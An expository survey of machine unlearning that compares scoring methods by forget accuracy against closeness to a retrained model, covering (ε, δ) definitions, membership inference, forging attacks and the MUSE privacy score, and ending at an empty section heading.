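# Judging machine unlearning by closeness to a retrained model

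## Removing data or abilities from a trained model, and two ways to score it

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data, or an ability that came from them, no longer affects its behaviour. A neural network's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them slightly after each small batch of examples to improve the network's predictions. The trained model runs without the dataset and contains no list of the examples, but their influence remains in the weights. Unlearning is needed because deleting a record from the dataset affects only models trained on it later and leaves the existing model unchanged.

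Deleting a record is easy for some simple models. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use the training data only through sums. Each record adds its contribution to a running total, and a formula turns the total into weights, so a record can be deleted by subtracting its contribution and applying the formula again. A network trained step by step has no such separate contribution to subtract, because each adjustment depends on the weights produced by all the earlier ones, and a record therefore influences every later adjustment. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), a report on the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, calls tracing that influence accurately and efficiently an open problem.

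People want data or abilities removed from a model for several reasons. Privacy was the first. European data protection law gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", which Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, take to cover deployed models as well as databases. They also list copyrighted material, outdated information and instructions for misuse. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, add data that someone has tampered with or that contains harmful biases. A request can also come late. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, describe a surgical system that has learned from one surgeon after another when a patient whose operation helped train it asks for deletion. By then, several later rounds of training may have reused the same weights.

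The developer first trains the *original model* on all the data. A request splits the data into a *forget set* to be removed and a *retain set* to be kept. An unlearning method turns the original model into an *unlearned model*. The reference for comparison is the *retrained model*, which the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. In the NeurIPS competition, the original model sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups. The forget set held about 2% of the training images, showing people who, in the scenario, had asked for deletion. The organisers put all of each person's pictures in the same set.

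### Exact and approximate unlearning

Retraining a model without the data certainly satisfies a removal request, but retraining a large model for every request takes too much computation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort the alternatives by what they guarantee. An *exact* method produces the model that retraining would have produced. A *certified* method comes with a statistical bound on the difference, such as (ε, δ)-unlearning, which limits how much the probability of any outcome may differ between the unlearned and retrained models. A *heuristic* method has no guarantee, and most methods for deep networks are heuristic. Any method that isn't exact is usually called *approximate unlearning*.

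Typical approximate methods train the model briefly after its original training. Finetuning on the retain set continues the original training without the forget set, in the hope that the influence of the missing examples fades. Gradient ascent updates the model to increase its error on the forget set. A third method trains the model on the forget set with random labels.

Exact unlearning involves trade-offs even where it is possible. For deep networks, Triantafillou and colleagues know of no exact method except retraining all or part of the model. A developer can divide the data among several sub-models and retrain only those that contained a deleted record, but a request that affects every sub-model still requires retraining them all, and the combined model may be less accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid retraining with a deletion method that takes little computation and matched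 a full retrain in all 2,400 requests they tried, up to rounding error. To cover every weight, they had to use hand-designed image features, and the resulting model classified only 49% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee then didn't cover the data used to train that network.

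Retraining can return many different models, because training is random. A random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data with different seeds end with slightly different weights and disagree on some predictions. Exact unlearning by a random procedure therefore means producing the same distribution of models as retraining. An unlearned model should not be penalized for differing from one retrained model by no more than retrained models differ from each other. The competition used 512 retrained models for its scoring.

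### Removal scores and closeness scores

The easiest check on an unlearning method is the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set, the data it should have lost. This accuracy can be scored in two ways. Under a *removal score*, lower accuracy is always better. Under a *closeness score*, the target is the retrained model's accuracy, and anything higher or lower counts against the method.

The readings differ because models generalise. A model trained on thousands of faces can estimate the age of someone who wasn't in its training data. In the competition, retrained models put 85.6% of the forget set into the correct age group, although they had never been trained on pictures of those people. Simple finetuning left accuracy at 93.6%, which is eight points too high. This is *under-forgetting*, because the model still responds to the forget set more like training data than a retrained model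 does.

Suppose another method lowered accuracy on the forget set to 10%. A removal score would rank it far above finetuning and even far above retraining, which is the result the other methods are trying to imitate. A closeness score would rank it last, 75.6 points from the target. Such a model would not behave as if it had never seen the faces, because the retrained model, which never saw them, gets 85.6% right. The competition's forget set came from only two of the ten age groups, and overwhelmingly from the most common one, so a program that always guessed that group would be right most of the time. To be wrong nine times in ten, a model must either have lost the ability to recognize the most common age group, which is *collateral damage*, or have learned to avoid the correct answer for these particular people. Retraining does neither. Scoring below the retrained model on the forget set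 is called *over-forgetting*.

The target forget accuracy depends on what the request removes. If it removes a whole class, the retrained model has no example with that label and never predicts it. Gao and colleagues found exactly 0% forget accuracy for retrained models on three image collections, so the two scoring methods agree about the forget set when whole classes are removed. Vahedifar and colleagues also deleted smaller units, got quite different targets, and concluded that forget accuracy "should not be minimized blindly". Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. In the two main benchmarks, the original models answered at least 95% of the forget questions correctly, and the retrained ones still answered 77% to 85% correctly.

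| What the request removes | Retrained model's accuracy on the forget set | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image classes | 0% | Gao and colleagues |
| One subclass within a broader class (CIFAR-100) | 23–24% | Vahedifar and colleagues |
| Individual images (CIFAR-100, small network) | 69.5% | Vahedifar and colleagues |
| Questions about pictures | 77–85% | Khan and colleagues |
| All pictures of certain people | 85.6% | Triantafillou and colleagues |

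Khan and colleagues then tested whether a better removal score means that a model is closer to the retrained one. They made 234 unlearned models with six methods at three strengths of update, and measured each one's distance from the retrained model as the gap in forget accuracy plus the gap in retain accuracy. Over all the models, lower forget accuracy went with a *greater* distance (a pooled rank correlation of −0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). This was due to the harsh updates. In 64 models retain accuracy had fallen below 70%, and among these the negative correlation was nearly perfect. Among the other 170 the correlation was +0.47, so lower forget accuracy tended to mean a smaller distance. A removal score is therefore a fair guide until the model's forget accuracy falls to that of the retrained model, and a bad one after that. A developer cannot tell from the score which side of this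 target the model is on. The study used a single retrained model for each setting, so the individual distances partly reflect the random seed, but that alone is unlikely to explain a reversal of this size.

### Both yardsticks in current use

Recent papers differ on whether to score unlearning by low forget accuracy or by closeness to a retrained model, and some use both standards inconsistently. Gao and colleagues write that an effective method "should substantially reduce" forget accuracy, which is harmless in their setting because they remove whole classes. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) define unlearning as "behavior indistinguishable from training on" the retain set, but they report forget accuracy with the rule "lower indicates better forgetting". Their forget sets contain 15% or 50% of the images in two CIFAR-10 classes, so a retrained network would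 still learn to recognise both classes from the remaining images. In one comparison, they applied the same unlearning method to a small network whose training had stopped early and to one that had trained much longer. Forget accuracy was 25.07% for the first and 3.70% for the second, which they count as the better result. Random guessing among ten classes would get about 10%, and the second network's accuracy on the data it was supposed to keep had also dropped to about 27%.

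*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports "complete unlearning" when accuracy on the aquarium fish in CIFAR-100 reaches 0.00%. Zero is the right target if the correct label is "aquarium fish", because a retrained model could never output that label. If "fish" is enough, a model retrained on the other fish in the retain set would get some of them right, as in the subclass deletions of Vahedifar and colleagues.

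Other work measures closeness directly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) averages the gaps to the retrained model over several measures and treats a small average as "closer to the optimal solution". *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) rates a method well if its change in forget accuracy ends up "approaching the accuracy of the retrained model". Khan and colleagues say unlearning should leave a model where retraining would have left it, "not as far from the original model as possible".

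Some papers use both. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) marks lower forget accuracy as better for whole classes. For randomly chosen examples it drops that measure and turns to a privacy test, on which "values closer to the Retraining baseline indicate successful unlearning". That is a sensible division of labour. *Unmerge* (2026) prints the two kinds of score in one table, with forget accuracy marked as better when lower and, beneath it, a combined score called ToW on which the retrained model gets 1. The combined score multiplies together one minus the gap to the retrained model on the forget, retain and test data. One older method, NegTV, brought forget accuracy down to 0.26%, almost the retrained model's zero, but lost about ten points on the retain set and twelve on the test set:

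(1 − 0.0026) × (1 − 0.1028) × (1 − 0.1189) ≈ 0.79.

Training on random labels left forget accuracy at 16.26% but still scored better, at 0.84, because it did almost no damage elsewhere. The two measures can therefore rank methods in opposite orders when performance outside the forget set is included, even if they share a target for the forget set.

Removal scores persist partly because computing them doesn't require training a second model. There is also an argument of principle for them. Asif and Amiri hold that "forgetting must take precedence", since a model that keeps harmful content fails on safety or compliance whatever else it can do. Their method therefore raises the error on the forget set before repairing the rest of the model's performance, and it doesn't use retraining to set a target for that error.

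### Membership inference

Accuracy is a coarse measure, and it may be the wrong one for privacy. A person who asked for deletion probably cares less about whether a model guesses their age correctly than about whether an outsider can tell that their photograph was in the training set. *Membership inference* tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training set. It works because models tend to give more confident answers on examples they trained on than on new ones. In the version that Khan and colleagues use, the attacker trains a simple classifier to distinguish the forget set from test questions that no model trained on, using the model's confidence on each. If the classifier does no better than chance, this attack has found no trace of the forget set, though a stronger attack might.

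Liang and Li set the goal for effective unlearning at 50% success, or chance level, for an attack that tries to tell forgotten examples from test examples. But the two groups can differ for reasons unrelated to training, and then even a retrained model fails to reach 50%. In one setting tested by Khan and colleagues, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the retrained model scored 0.19 and the original model 0.01. A rule that prefers lower scores would favor the original model, which had unlearned nothing, over the retrained model, which never had the forgotten data. It is safer to check whether the attack does better on the unlearned model than on retrained ones.

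Even exact unlearning is vulnerable to one kind of membership inference, in which an attacker who saved a copy of the model before a deletion compares it with the version after. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried this on their exact method, a deleted record looked more suspicious than a record outside the training data in 89% to 98% of random pairings, where chance is 50%. With only the new model, the attacker did no better than chance. Matching the retrained model makes the new model behave as if the record had never been there, but it doesn't hide the deletion request from an attacker who has both versions.

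### Removing data and removing abilities

When a request concerns particular records, the retrained model defines the right behaviour. If it can still estimate the age of a person who withdrew their photographs, nobody has a grievance, because it learned to do so from other people. Many requests instead aim to remove an ability. A developer may want an image generator that cannot produce a certain sort of picture, or a language model without some dangerous knowledge, and not much care which training examples the ability came from. The forget set is then only a sample of the relevant material, and the retain set may contain more that nobody has noticed. The priority that Asif and Amiri give to forgetting suits this purpose, but applied to a patient's record, it would make the model forget more than retraining would.

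A backdoor experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that the two aims can conflict. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding doctored images to the training data, so that any picture with a certain trigger fools the trained network. The defender in the experiment knew only 10% of the doctored images. Retraining without those left the attack working 76% to 100% of the time, because the other 90% were still in the training data. Editing a single layer of the network cut the success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Judged by closeness to the retrained model, the edit removed far too much of the backdoor, yet no defender would prefer the retrained model. The low success rate didn't prove that the backdoor was gone, however, because earlier layers still stored the trigger and the attack came back after one to ten further training steps.

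## What "as if never trained" means formally

If training involved no randomness, the retain set would lead to exactly one model, and "as if never trained" would mean returning that model. The earliest definition had this form. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning". As *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) summarises it, the definition required an algorithm to give the same output after deleting a record as if it had never seen that record. Cao and Yang's methods were fast and deterministic, but worked only on highly structured problems.

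That form doesn't fit a network trained from a random seed. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) require an unlearning method to produce the same distribution of models as retraining. A single unlearned network, looked at alone, can't violate this condition, since even very odd weights might be a rare but legitimate result of retraining. The condition also doesn't guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues point out that a system that published its entire training set could satisfy it by publishing the remaining data after a deletion.

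Most fast methods cannot achieve equal probabilities, so later definitions allow a gap of a stated size. *Certified removal*, which also dates from 2019, does this for linear models. A single calculation, the Newton update, moves the weights close to where retraining would put them, and random noise added during training hides the small remaining error. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) restates the certified removal guarantee as a pair of inequalities. Their form comes from *differential privacy*, a way of adding noise to a computation so that the result hardly depends on any one person's record.

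### The two inequalities

Let E be any set of possible models, such as all those with a forget accuracy below 60%. Write U(E) for the probability that training on all the data and then unlearning gives a model in E, and R(E) for the probability that retraining does. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every E,

U(E) ≤ e^ε · R(E) + δ

R(E) ≤ e^ε · U(E) + δ.

The factor e^ε is the largest ratio allowed between the two probabilities. For ε = 0.1 it is about 1.105, so unlearning may make an outcome at most 10.5% more likely than retraining does, and vice versa. The term δ is a small allowance for outcomes on which the ratio is larger. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are equal and the method is exact.

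The first inequality limits how much more often unlearning can return a given kind of model than retraining does, and the second limits how much less often. Suppose retraining gives a forget accuracy above 85% half the time and below 85% the other half, while the unlearning method always gives one below 85% and otherwise matches retraining. The first inequality then holds with δ = 0 and e^ε = 2, because no outcome is more than twice as likely under unlearning as under retraining. The second fails for every ε unless δ is at least 0.5. Anyone who saw a model above 85% would know it came from retraining. Ginart and colleagues give a one-sided version in an appendix and note that it permits this inference.

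The same limits apply whether E contains the models that do too well on the forget set or those that do too badly. For example, the retrained models for the competition's age classifier got 85.6% of the forget set right. Suppose that one retrained model in a thousand scores above 92% and one in a thousand scores below 79%. A method whose models always score above 92% under-forgets. With δ = 0, the first inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε × 0.001, so ε must be at least ln 1000, or about 6.9. A method whose models always score below 79% over-forgets, and the same calculation gives the same minimum ε. A removal score in effect checks only whether the method produces models with high forget accuracy too often.

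Published versions of the definition differ in which datasets and requests they cover and in what they compare the unlearned model with. Sekhari and colleagues require the inequalities to hold for every dataset and every request up to a given size. Triantafillou and colleagues fix one dataset and one forget set, which suits a competition but guarantees nothing about other requests. They compare the unlearned model with plain retraining, as above, whereas Sekhari and colleagues train on the retain set and then run the unlearning method on the result with an empty request. Any noise the method adds then appears on both sides of the comparison, so the training itself can stay free of noise, which produces a better model.

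The drawback of that convenience is that an unlearning method that ignored its input and always returned the same useless model would score ε = 0 and δ = 0, because it would return that model for an empty request too. It would fail a comparison with plain retraining. Sekhari and colleagues rule out the useless model with a separate limit on the model's error on new data.

A perfect deletion can make a model worse. Suppose a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads from 1,000 tosses, of which 500 were heads. If 100 deletion requests all concern heads, retraining gives 400/900, or 44%, and an exact unlearning method must also return 44%.

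### The same condition as a distance

Rearranging the first inequality gives U(E) − e^ε · R(E) ≤ δ. This must hold for every E, so it is enough to check the E that makes the left side largest. That largest value is the *hockey-stick divergence* between the two distributions. To calculate it, take each outcome's probability under unlearning, subtract e^ε times its probability under retraining, and add up the positive results. The name comes from the graph of max(t − e^ε, 0), where t is the ratio of the two probabilities, which stays flat at zero until t reaches e^ε and then rises. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) uses the case δ = 0, in which the divergence must be zero both from unlearned to retrained and from retrained to unlearned. Both directions have to be checked because swapping the distributions changes the value.

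An invented example with three outcomes shows how ε and δ trade off:

| Forget accuracy | Probability under retraining | Probability under unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 30% |
| Typical | 80% | 65% |
| High | 10% | 5% |

At ε = 0.1, only the low band contributes to the divergence from unlearned to retrained, which is 0.30 − 1.105 × 0.10 ≈ 0.19. In the other direction, the typical and high bands contribute about 0.08 and 0.04, which sum to 0.13 before rounding. The method therefore needs a δ of at least 0.19, far too large to be an allowance for rare events. At ε = 1 it needs only 0.03, and at ε = ln 3, about 1.1, it needs none. A method has a whole curve of these (ε, δ) pairs, so a stated ε means little without its δ.

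### Telling the two models apart

What an ε of 0.1 or 1 amounts to is easier to see from the side of an attacker who receives one model and has to decide whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. Following Triantafillou and colleagues, call it a false positive when the attacker takes an unlearned model for a retrained one, and a false negative when the attacker takes a retrained model for an unlearned one. Let E be the set of models that the attacker calls retrained. The false positive rate (FPR) is then U(E), and the false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − R(E). Putting these into the second inequality gives 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Applying the first inequality to the models outside E gives the same with the two rates exchanged. Rearranged, the pair reads

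FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ

FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

If ε and δ are small, no attacker can make both kinds of error rare, whatever rule they use and however much computing power they have.

Suppose the attacker makes both errors equally often and δ = 0. Each error rate is then at least 1/(1 + e^ε), so the attacker is right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, barely better than guessing, but 73.1% for ε = 1 and over 99% for ε = 5. An attacker may also make one error less often than the other. At ε = 1, for example, an attacker who mistakes only 1% of unlearned models for retrained ones can recognise at most 2.7% of the retrained ones. The acceptable ε depends on how much attacker success evaluators will tolerate. They can also substitute a real attacker's error rates into the inequalities to estimate a lower bound on ε.

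### An attacker who holds the original model

These limits apply to an attacker who sees a single model. Brimhall and colleagues give the attacker a good deal more. Their definition, *computational unlearning*, follows the games with which cryptographers define a secure cipher. A challenger and an adversary play it in seven steps:

1. The challenger describes the training and unlearning algorithms to the adversary.
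2. The adversary chooses a training dataset.
3. The challenger trains the original model on it and hands that model over.
4. The adversary chooses the forget set.
5. The challenger applies the unlearning method to the original model and, separately, retrains a model from scratch on the retain set.
6. The challenger presents the two models in an order decided by a coin toss.
7. The adversary guesses which is which.

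In the white-box version the adversary receives the weights, and in the black-box version it can only send inputs and read the outputs. A method passes if no adversary with feasible computing time can win with probability more than negligibly above one half. "Negligibly" means that the excess shrinks faster than any power of 1/λ as λ grows, where λ is a number that sets the level of security. The adversary chooses the forget set because data protection law lets users decide what to have deleted.

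Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, pass easily. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by the most similar of its stored training examples, so deleting an example from the store gives exactly the retrained model. Neural networks are harder. If the unlearning method is deterministic, the adversary can run it on the original model, obtain the same model as the challenger, and pick whichever of the two models matches. With random seeds, there is almost no chance that the retrained model also matches, so no deterministic unlearning method can pass when training is random. When training is deterministic, the adversary can do the retraining itself, so only a method that reproduces the retrained model exactly will pass.

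Brimhall and colleagues apply the theorem to several published methods. One, amnesiac unlearning, tracks the training batches that contained the forget data and then tries to reverse their effect. The experiments also include attacks that don't need such an exact match.

How much the theorem counts against a method is debatable, because the adversary wins without finding any trace of the deleted data. For example, a clustering method by Ginart and colleagues groups data around a few centres and rounds their positions to a randomly shifted grid. When asked to delete a record, it checks whether training without that record would have changed any rounded centre, and retrains only if so. Ginart and colleagues present this as exact deletion, and on six datasets it and a second method were on average over 100 times faster than standard retraining. Yet it would usually lose the game, because a fresh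 retraining shifts the grid again, so the adversary need only pick the model whose centres match the original's. That match reveals how the developer produced the model but nothing about the deleted record. Brimhall and colleagues themselves suggest withholding the original model as one way to relax the game, and think certified removal with a tight enough bound might then be a workable alternative.

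Brimhall and colleagues analyse one way of using noise to make an unlearning method less predictable. The developer adds differentially private noise to the model's answers and meets a deletion request by keeping the same model and drawing fresh noise. This passes the black-box game only if ε and δ are negligible, because the adversary may send very many queries and small differences add up. That much noise makes the model useless. The adversary may request the deletion of the entire dataset, and the unlearned model must then be indistinguishable from one that was never trained. Since the unlearned model is just the original with fresh noise, the original can't be any more useful than an untrained model. Capping the size of requests wouldn't help, because if removing any one record makes a negligible difference, removing all of them one after another does too.

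The proof covers only noise in the answers, and Brimhall and colleagues say that it doesn't necessarily extend to differentially private training. The collapse also depends on requiring a vanishing ε. With an ordinary fixed ε, Sekhari and colleagues show that differential privacy can handle many deletions when the model's error function is convex, meaning that any minimum training finds is the best one. A private model trained on n records with d weights can "forget" roughly n/√d of them without any change and still do well on new data. Their own algorithm, which takes account of the particular records in the request, can forget roughly n/d^(1/4). For a model with 10,000 weights, that is about ten times as many, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

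### Forged training records

All these definitions judge a model by how it could have been produced, and a model that was trained on the forget set might also have been produced without it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) turn this into an attack in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step averages the adjustments computed from a small batch of examples, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average. A developer who receives a deletion request can go through the original training log and look for a replacement for each batch that contained the record, choosing one that omits the record but produces nearly the same step. The new log describes a run that never used the record but ends in the weights the developer already has, so under these definitions the developer can claim to have unlearned the record without changing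 the model. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

Large batches make forging easier, because averages over many examples vary less. If the adjustment from a single example has variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, this average lies at least a distance t from the mean with probability at most σ²/(bt²). Two large batches from the same source will therefore usually agree to within 2t. Thudi and colleagues tried the attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each step, they drew random batches without the record and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step produced weights about 10⁻⁶ from those of the original step. Even when all the replacements came from 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. They forged a sample of individual steps,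 not a full training run, and call the results initial.

They conclude that defining approximate unlearning as closeness to a retrained model's weights is contradictory, because the same weights count as both unlearned and not unlearned. A training log can't prove exact unlearning. In their view, unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and a developer can show an auditor only that it ran a suitable algorithm.

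This is decisive against any definition that a single set of weights can satisfy. It has less force against (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares probabilities. Ordinary retraining draws its batches at random, so it may be unlikely to produce the original weights even if some hand-picked sequence of batches would. A developer who returned the original age classifier unchanged would return a model with unusually high forget accuracy far more often than retraining would. Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that the forger could also choose batches with whatever probabilities reproduce the original model's distribution. But that replaces the training algorithm that the definition uses as its reference. In their proofs, they put no restriction on how the developer selects batches, and they accept that excluding such cases would require constraints on the training process.

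Doing nothing can sometimes be legitimate. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle from borrowed bricks. They ask whether the builder may leave the castle alone when one friend wants a brick back but another has lent an identical one that is still unused. If the retain set contains a copy of the deleted record, retraining may well give almost the same model, in which case a developer who changes almost nothing meets the standard.

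An outsider who receives one model and one log may still be unable to tell honest retraining from a forgery. Thudi and colleagues grant that certified methods give rigorous guarantees about the model, but want a further check that the developer ran the certified algorithm. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a computer carried out a particular calculation. An evaluator who can run both the unlearning method and the retraining many times can compare the two distributions directly. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions tied to a retrained model as generally not auditable, and replaces the retrained model with a statistical independence condition that an auditor can test on outputs. Its theorem shows that this condition, together with a limit on lost usefulness, implies approximate unlearning in the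 older, retraining-based sense.

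## How forgetting too much gives itself away

Outsiders can often query a finished model even if they can't inspect its training run. If the developer pushed the forgetting too far, the model's answers may reveal which examples were deleted. A retrained model should respond to a deleted photograph as it would to any other photograph it never saw. Any difference is easy to check with the *loss*, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. For a classifier, the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6.

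Suppose a retrained age classifier has a loss between 0.05 and 3 on nearly every new photograph, while the original model has a loss near 0.01 on the photographs it trained on. If the loss on a deleted photograph stays near 0.01 after unlearning, an observer can infer that the photograph was in the training set. If unlearning raises the loss to 1, the photograph looks like a new one. If unlearning raises it to 9, the model gives the correct age group a probability of about 1 in 8,000. New photographs almost never have a loss that high, so an observer can infer that this one was in the training set and that the developer removed it.

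Gradient ascent overshoots easily because the loss has no upper limit, and the forgetting accelerates as it proceeds. Each step pushes down the model's internal score for the correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the current probability of that answer. For a well-learned photograph with p = 0.99, this factor is 0.01, but by the time p has fallen to 0.1, it is 0.9. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *FaLW* that any method with access only to the forget set is prone to severe over-forgetting because it has no natural stopping point.

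Training on the retain set at the same time limits over-forgetting but may not eliminate it. SalUn, which does this, still gave forgotten images lower probabilities than the retrained model did in all the settings that Yu and colleagues examined. They judge each image separately, counting it as over-forgotten if the unlearned model's probability for the correct class is below the retrained model's by more than a small threshold, and as under-forgotten if it is above by more than that threshold. When they drew the forget set unevenly from the classes, as would happen with a single customer's shopping history, existing methods over-forgot some images and under-forgot others. The average over the forget set can then match the retrained model's even though many individual images differ noticeably.

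### The Streisand effect

Researchers call this kind of exposure the *Streisand effect*, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Golatkar and colleagues brought the term into work on unlearning in 2020, and later papers cited the effect as a reason to match the retrained model. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) warns that a large gap between the unlearned and retrained models can produce unusual behaviour that reveals information about the forgotten examples.

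*Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) checks for this effect by comparing the model's confusion matrices on forgotten images and on test images from CIFAR-10. A confusion matrix counts how often a model mistakes each class for each other class. The two matrices looked alike, so the paper concludes that its method gives no extra hint of the forget set. This is fairly weak evidence because confusion matrices leave out the model's confidence, which membership inference mostly relies on.

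### A privacy score with a sign

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, introduced a measure that distinguishes forgetting too little from forgetting too much. In its News part, the forget, retain and held-out sets are random groups of BBC articles. In its Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is pages from a fan wiki about them. Lee and colleagues made the original model by taking a pretrained model with about 7 billion parameters, which had not been trained on these texts, and training it further on the forget and retain sets. They made the retrained model by training the same pretrained model on the retain set alone.

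Their attack, Min-K% Prob, scores a passage by how poorly the model predicts its least likely words. The *AUC* then summarises how well this score separates the forget set from the held-out set. Here it is the chance that a random forget passage is harder for the model to predict than a random held-out passage. On News the original model's AUC is close to 0, because it predicts nearly every forget passage better than the held-out ones. The retrained model's is 0.47, about what a coin toss would give. An AUC near 1 would expose the forget set just as completely as an AUC near 0. The privacy score compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

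PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

A negative value means under-forgetting and a positive value means over-forgetting. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%. On News, the possible values run from −100% to about +113%, because an AUC must be between 0 and 1.

They tested eight methods. Three use gradient ascent, either alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Another three use negative preference optimization (NPO), with the same variations. NPO lowers the probability of the forget text while limiting how far the model moves from the original. The task vector method trains the original model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. "Who's Harry Potter" also uses an overfitted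 model, but it leaves the original weights alone and shifts the next-word probabilities away from those of the overfitted model.

| Model | PrivLeak on News (%) | PrivLeak on Books (%) | Score on retain-set questions, News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Original | −99.8 | −57.5 | 55.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 108.1 | −26.5 | 27.3 |
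| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | −96.1 | −40.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 24.4 | −24.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 105.8 | −30.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO with drift penalty | −95.8 | −43.5 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | −99.8 | −57.5 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 109.6 | 56.5 | 28.3 |

On News, plain gradient ascent, plain NPO, both versions with retain-set training, and Who's Harry Potter over-forget. The two versions with a drift penalty and the task vector under-forget, and barely improve on the original model. On Books, every method except Who's Harry Potter under-forgets. (The published table labels Who's Harry Potter as under-forgetting on News, but its score there is positive, which by the formula means the opposite.)

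Gradient ascent with retain-set training scores 108.1% on News, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. In about 98 of 100 random pairs, the forget passage was harder to predict. The attack could therefore identify the forget set almost as well as before unlearning, by picking the harder passage instead of the easier one. An evaluator who only checked that the forget passages no longer looked familiar would have passed this model.

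Plain gradient ascent had the PrivLeak score closest to zero on News, but only by ruining the model, which scored zero on questions about the retain set. When a model predicts all text badly, its predictions differ little between forgotten and unseen passages. A good PrivLeak score therefore means little unless the model has also kept its performance elsewhere.

A model can also forget too much of a text's wording and too little of its content. After NPO with retain-set training on News, the model reproduced almost none of the forget text word for word, scoring 1.2 against 20.8 for the retrained model. Yet it scored 54.6 on questions about facts in the forget set, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model.

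*EvoMU* (2026) still uses PrivLeak, but warns that the underlying attack can be sensitive to how the evaluator splits the data and can vary widely between random samples. A score of 5.2% is therefore weak evidence that a model exceeds a 5% limit. Scores near 100% or −100% are less likely to be due to sampling.

### Telling unlearned image classifiers from retrained ones

Brimhall and colleagues also ran experiments based on their game, in which an attacker who holds the original model must tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. They used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, and trained the original and retrained models for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.

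The four unlearning methods were amnesiac unlearning, "bad teacher" unlearning, selective synaptic dampening and certified deep unlearning. Bad teacher unlearning trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set. This makes over-forgetting the goal, since a random network's predictions are no better than chance. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that carry the most information about the forget set. Certified deep unlearning extends the Newton update of certified removal to neural networks and adds noise.

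The attacker had two scores to choose from. The first came from an ordinary membership inference attack on the forget set. The second measured how far a candidate's predictions were from those of the original model. For each forget image x, Brimhall and colleagues added a little random noise n and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance-like measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then summed over the forget set:

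score of candidate M = Σ D(M(x + n) ‖ original(x + n)).

Each of the 128 trials used a different random forget set. The attacker succeeded more than 60% of the time at every forget-set size, compared with 50% for random guessing, and did better as the forget set grew. Over 128 trials, even a 60% success rate is significantly above chance at the 5% level. When the request removed a whole class of 5,000 images, the attacker was right every time with either score.

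Models from the three methods without formal guarantees could usually be told apart from retrained ones because they scored too low on membership inference. The only exception was selective synaptic dampening with more than 30 images to forget. Developers often design such methods to minimize this score, and papers report a low score as a success. Brimhall and colleagues advise aiming instead for the score of a model that never saw the forget set.

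A second experiment varied the noise in certified deep unlearning from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, in powers of ten, with forget sets of 1,000 images. The divergence score identified the unlearned model in every trial at every noise level. With little noise, the unlearned model stayed much closer to the original than a retrained model does. More noise moved it further from the original, and the typical scores of unlearned and retrained models crossed somewhere between the tested levels of 0.001 and 0.01. Near that point, the score would be less useful to an attacker. A developer could therefore tune the noise to defeat this test without removing any more of the data's influence.

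### Leftovers, descent and marks of removal

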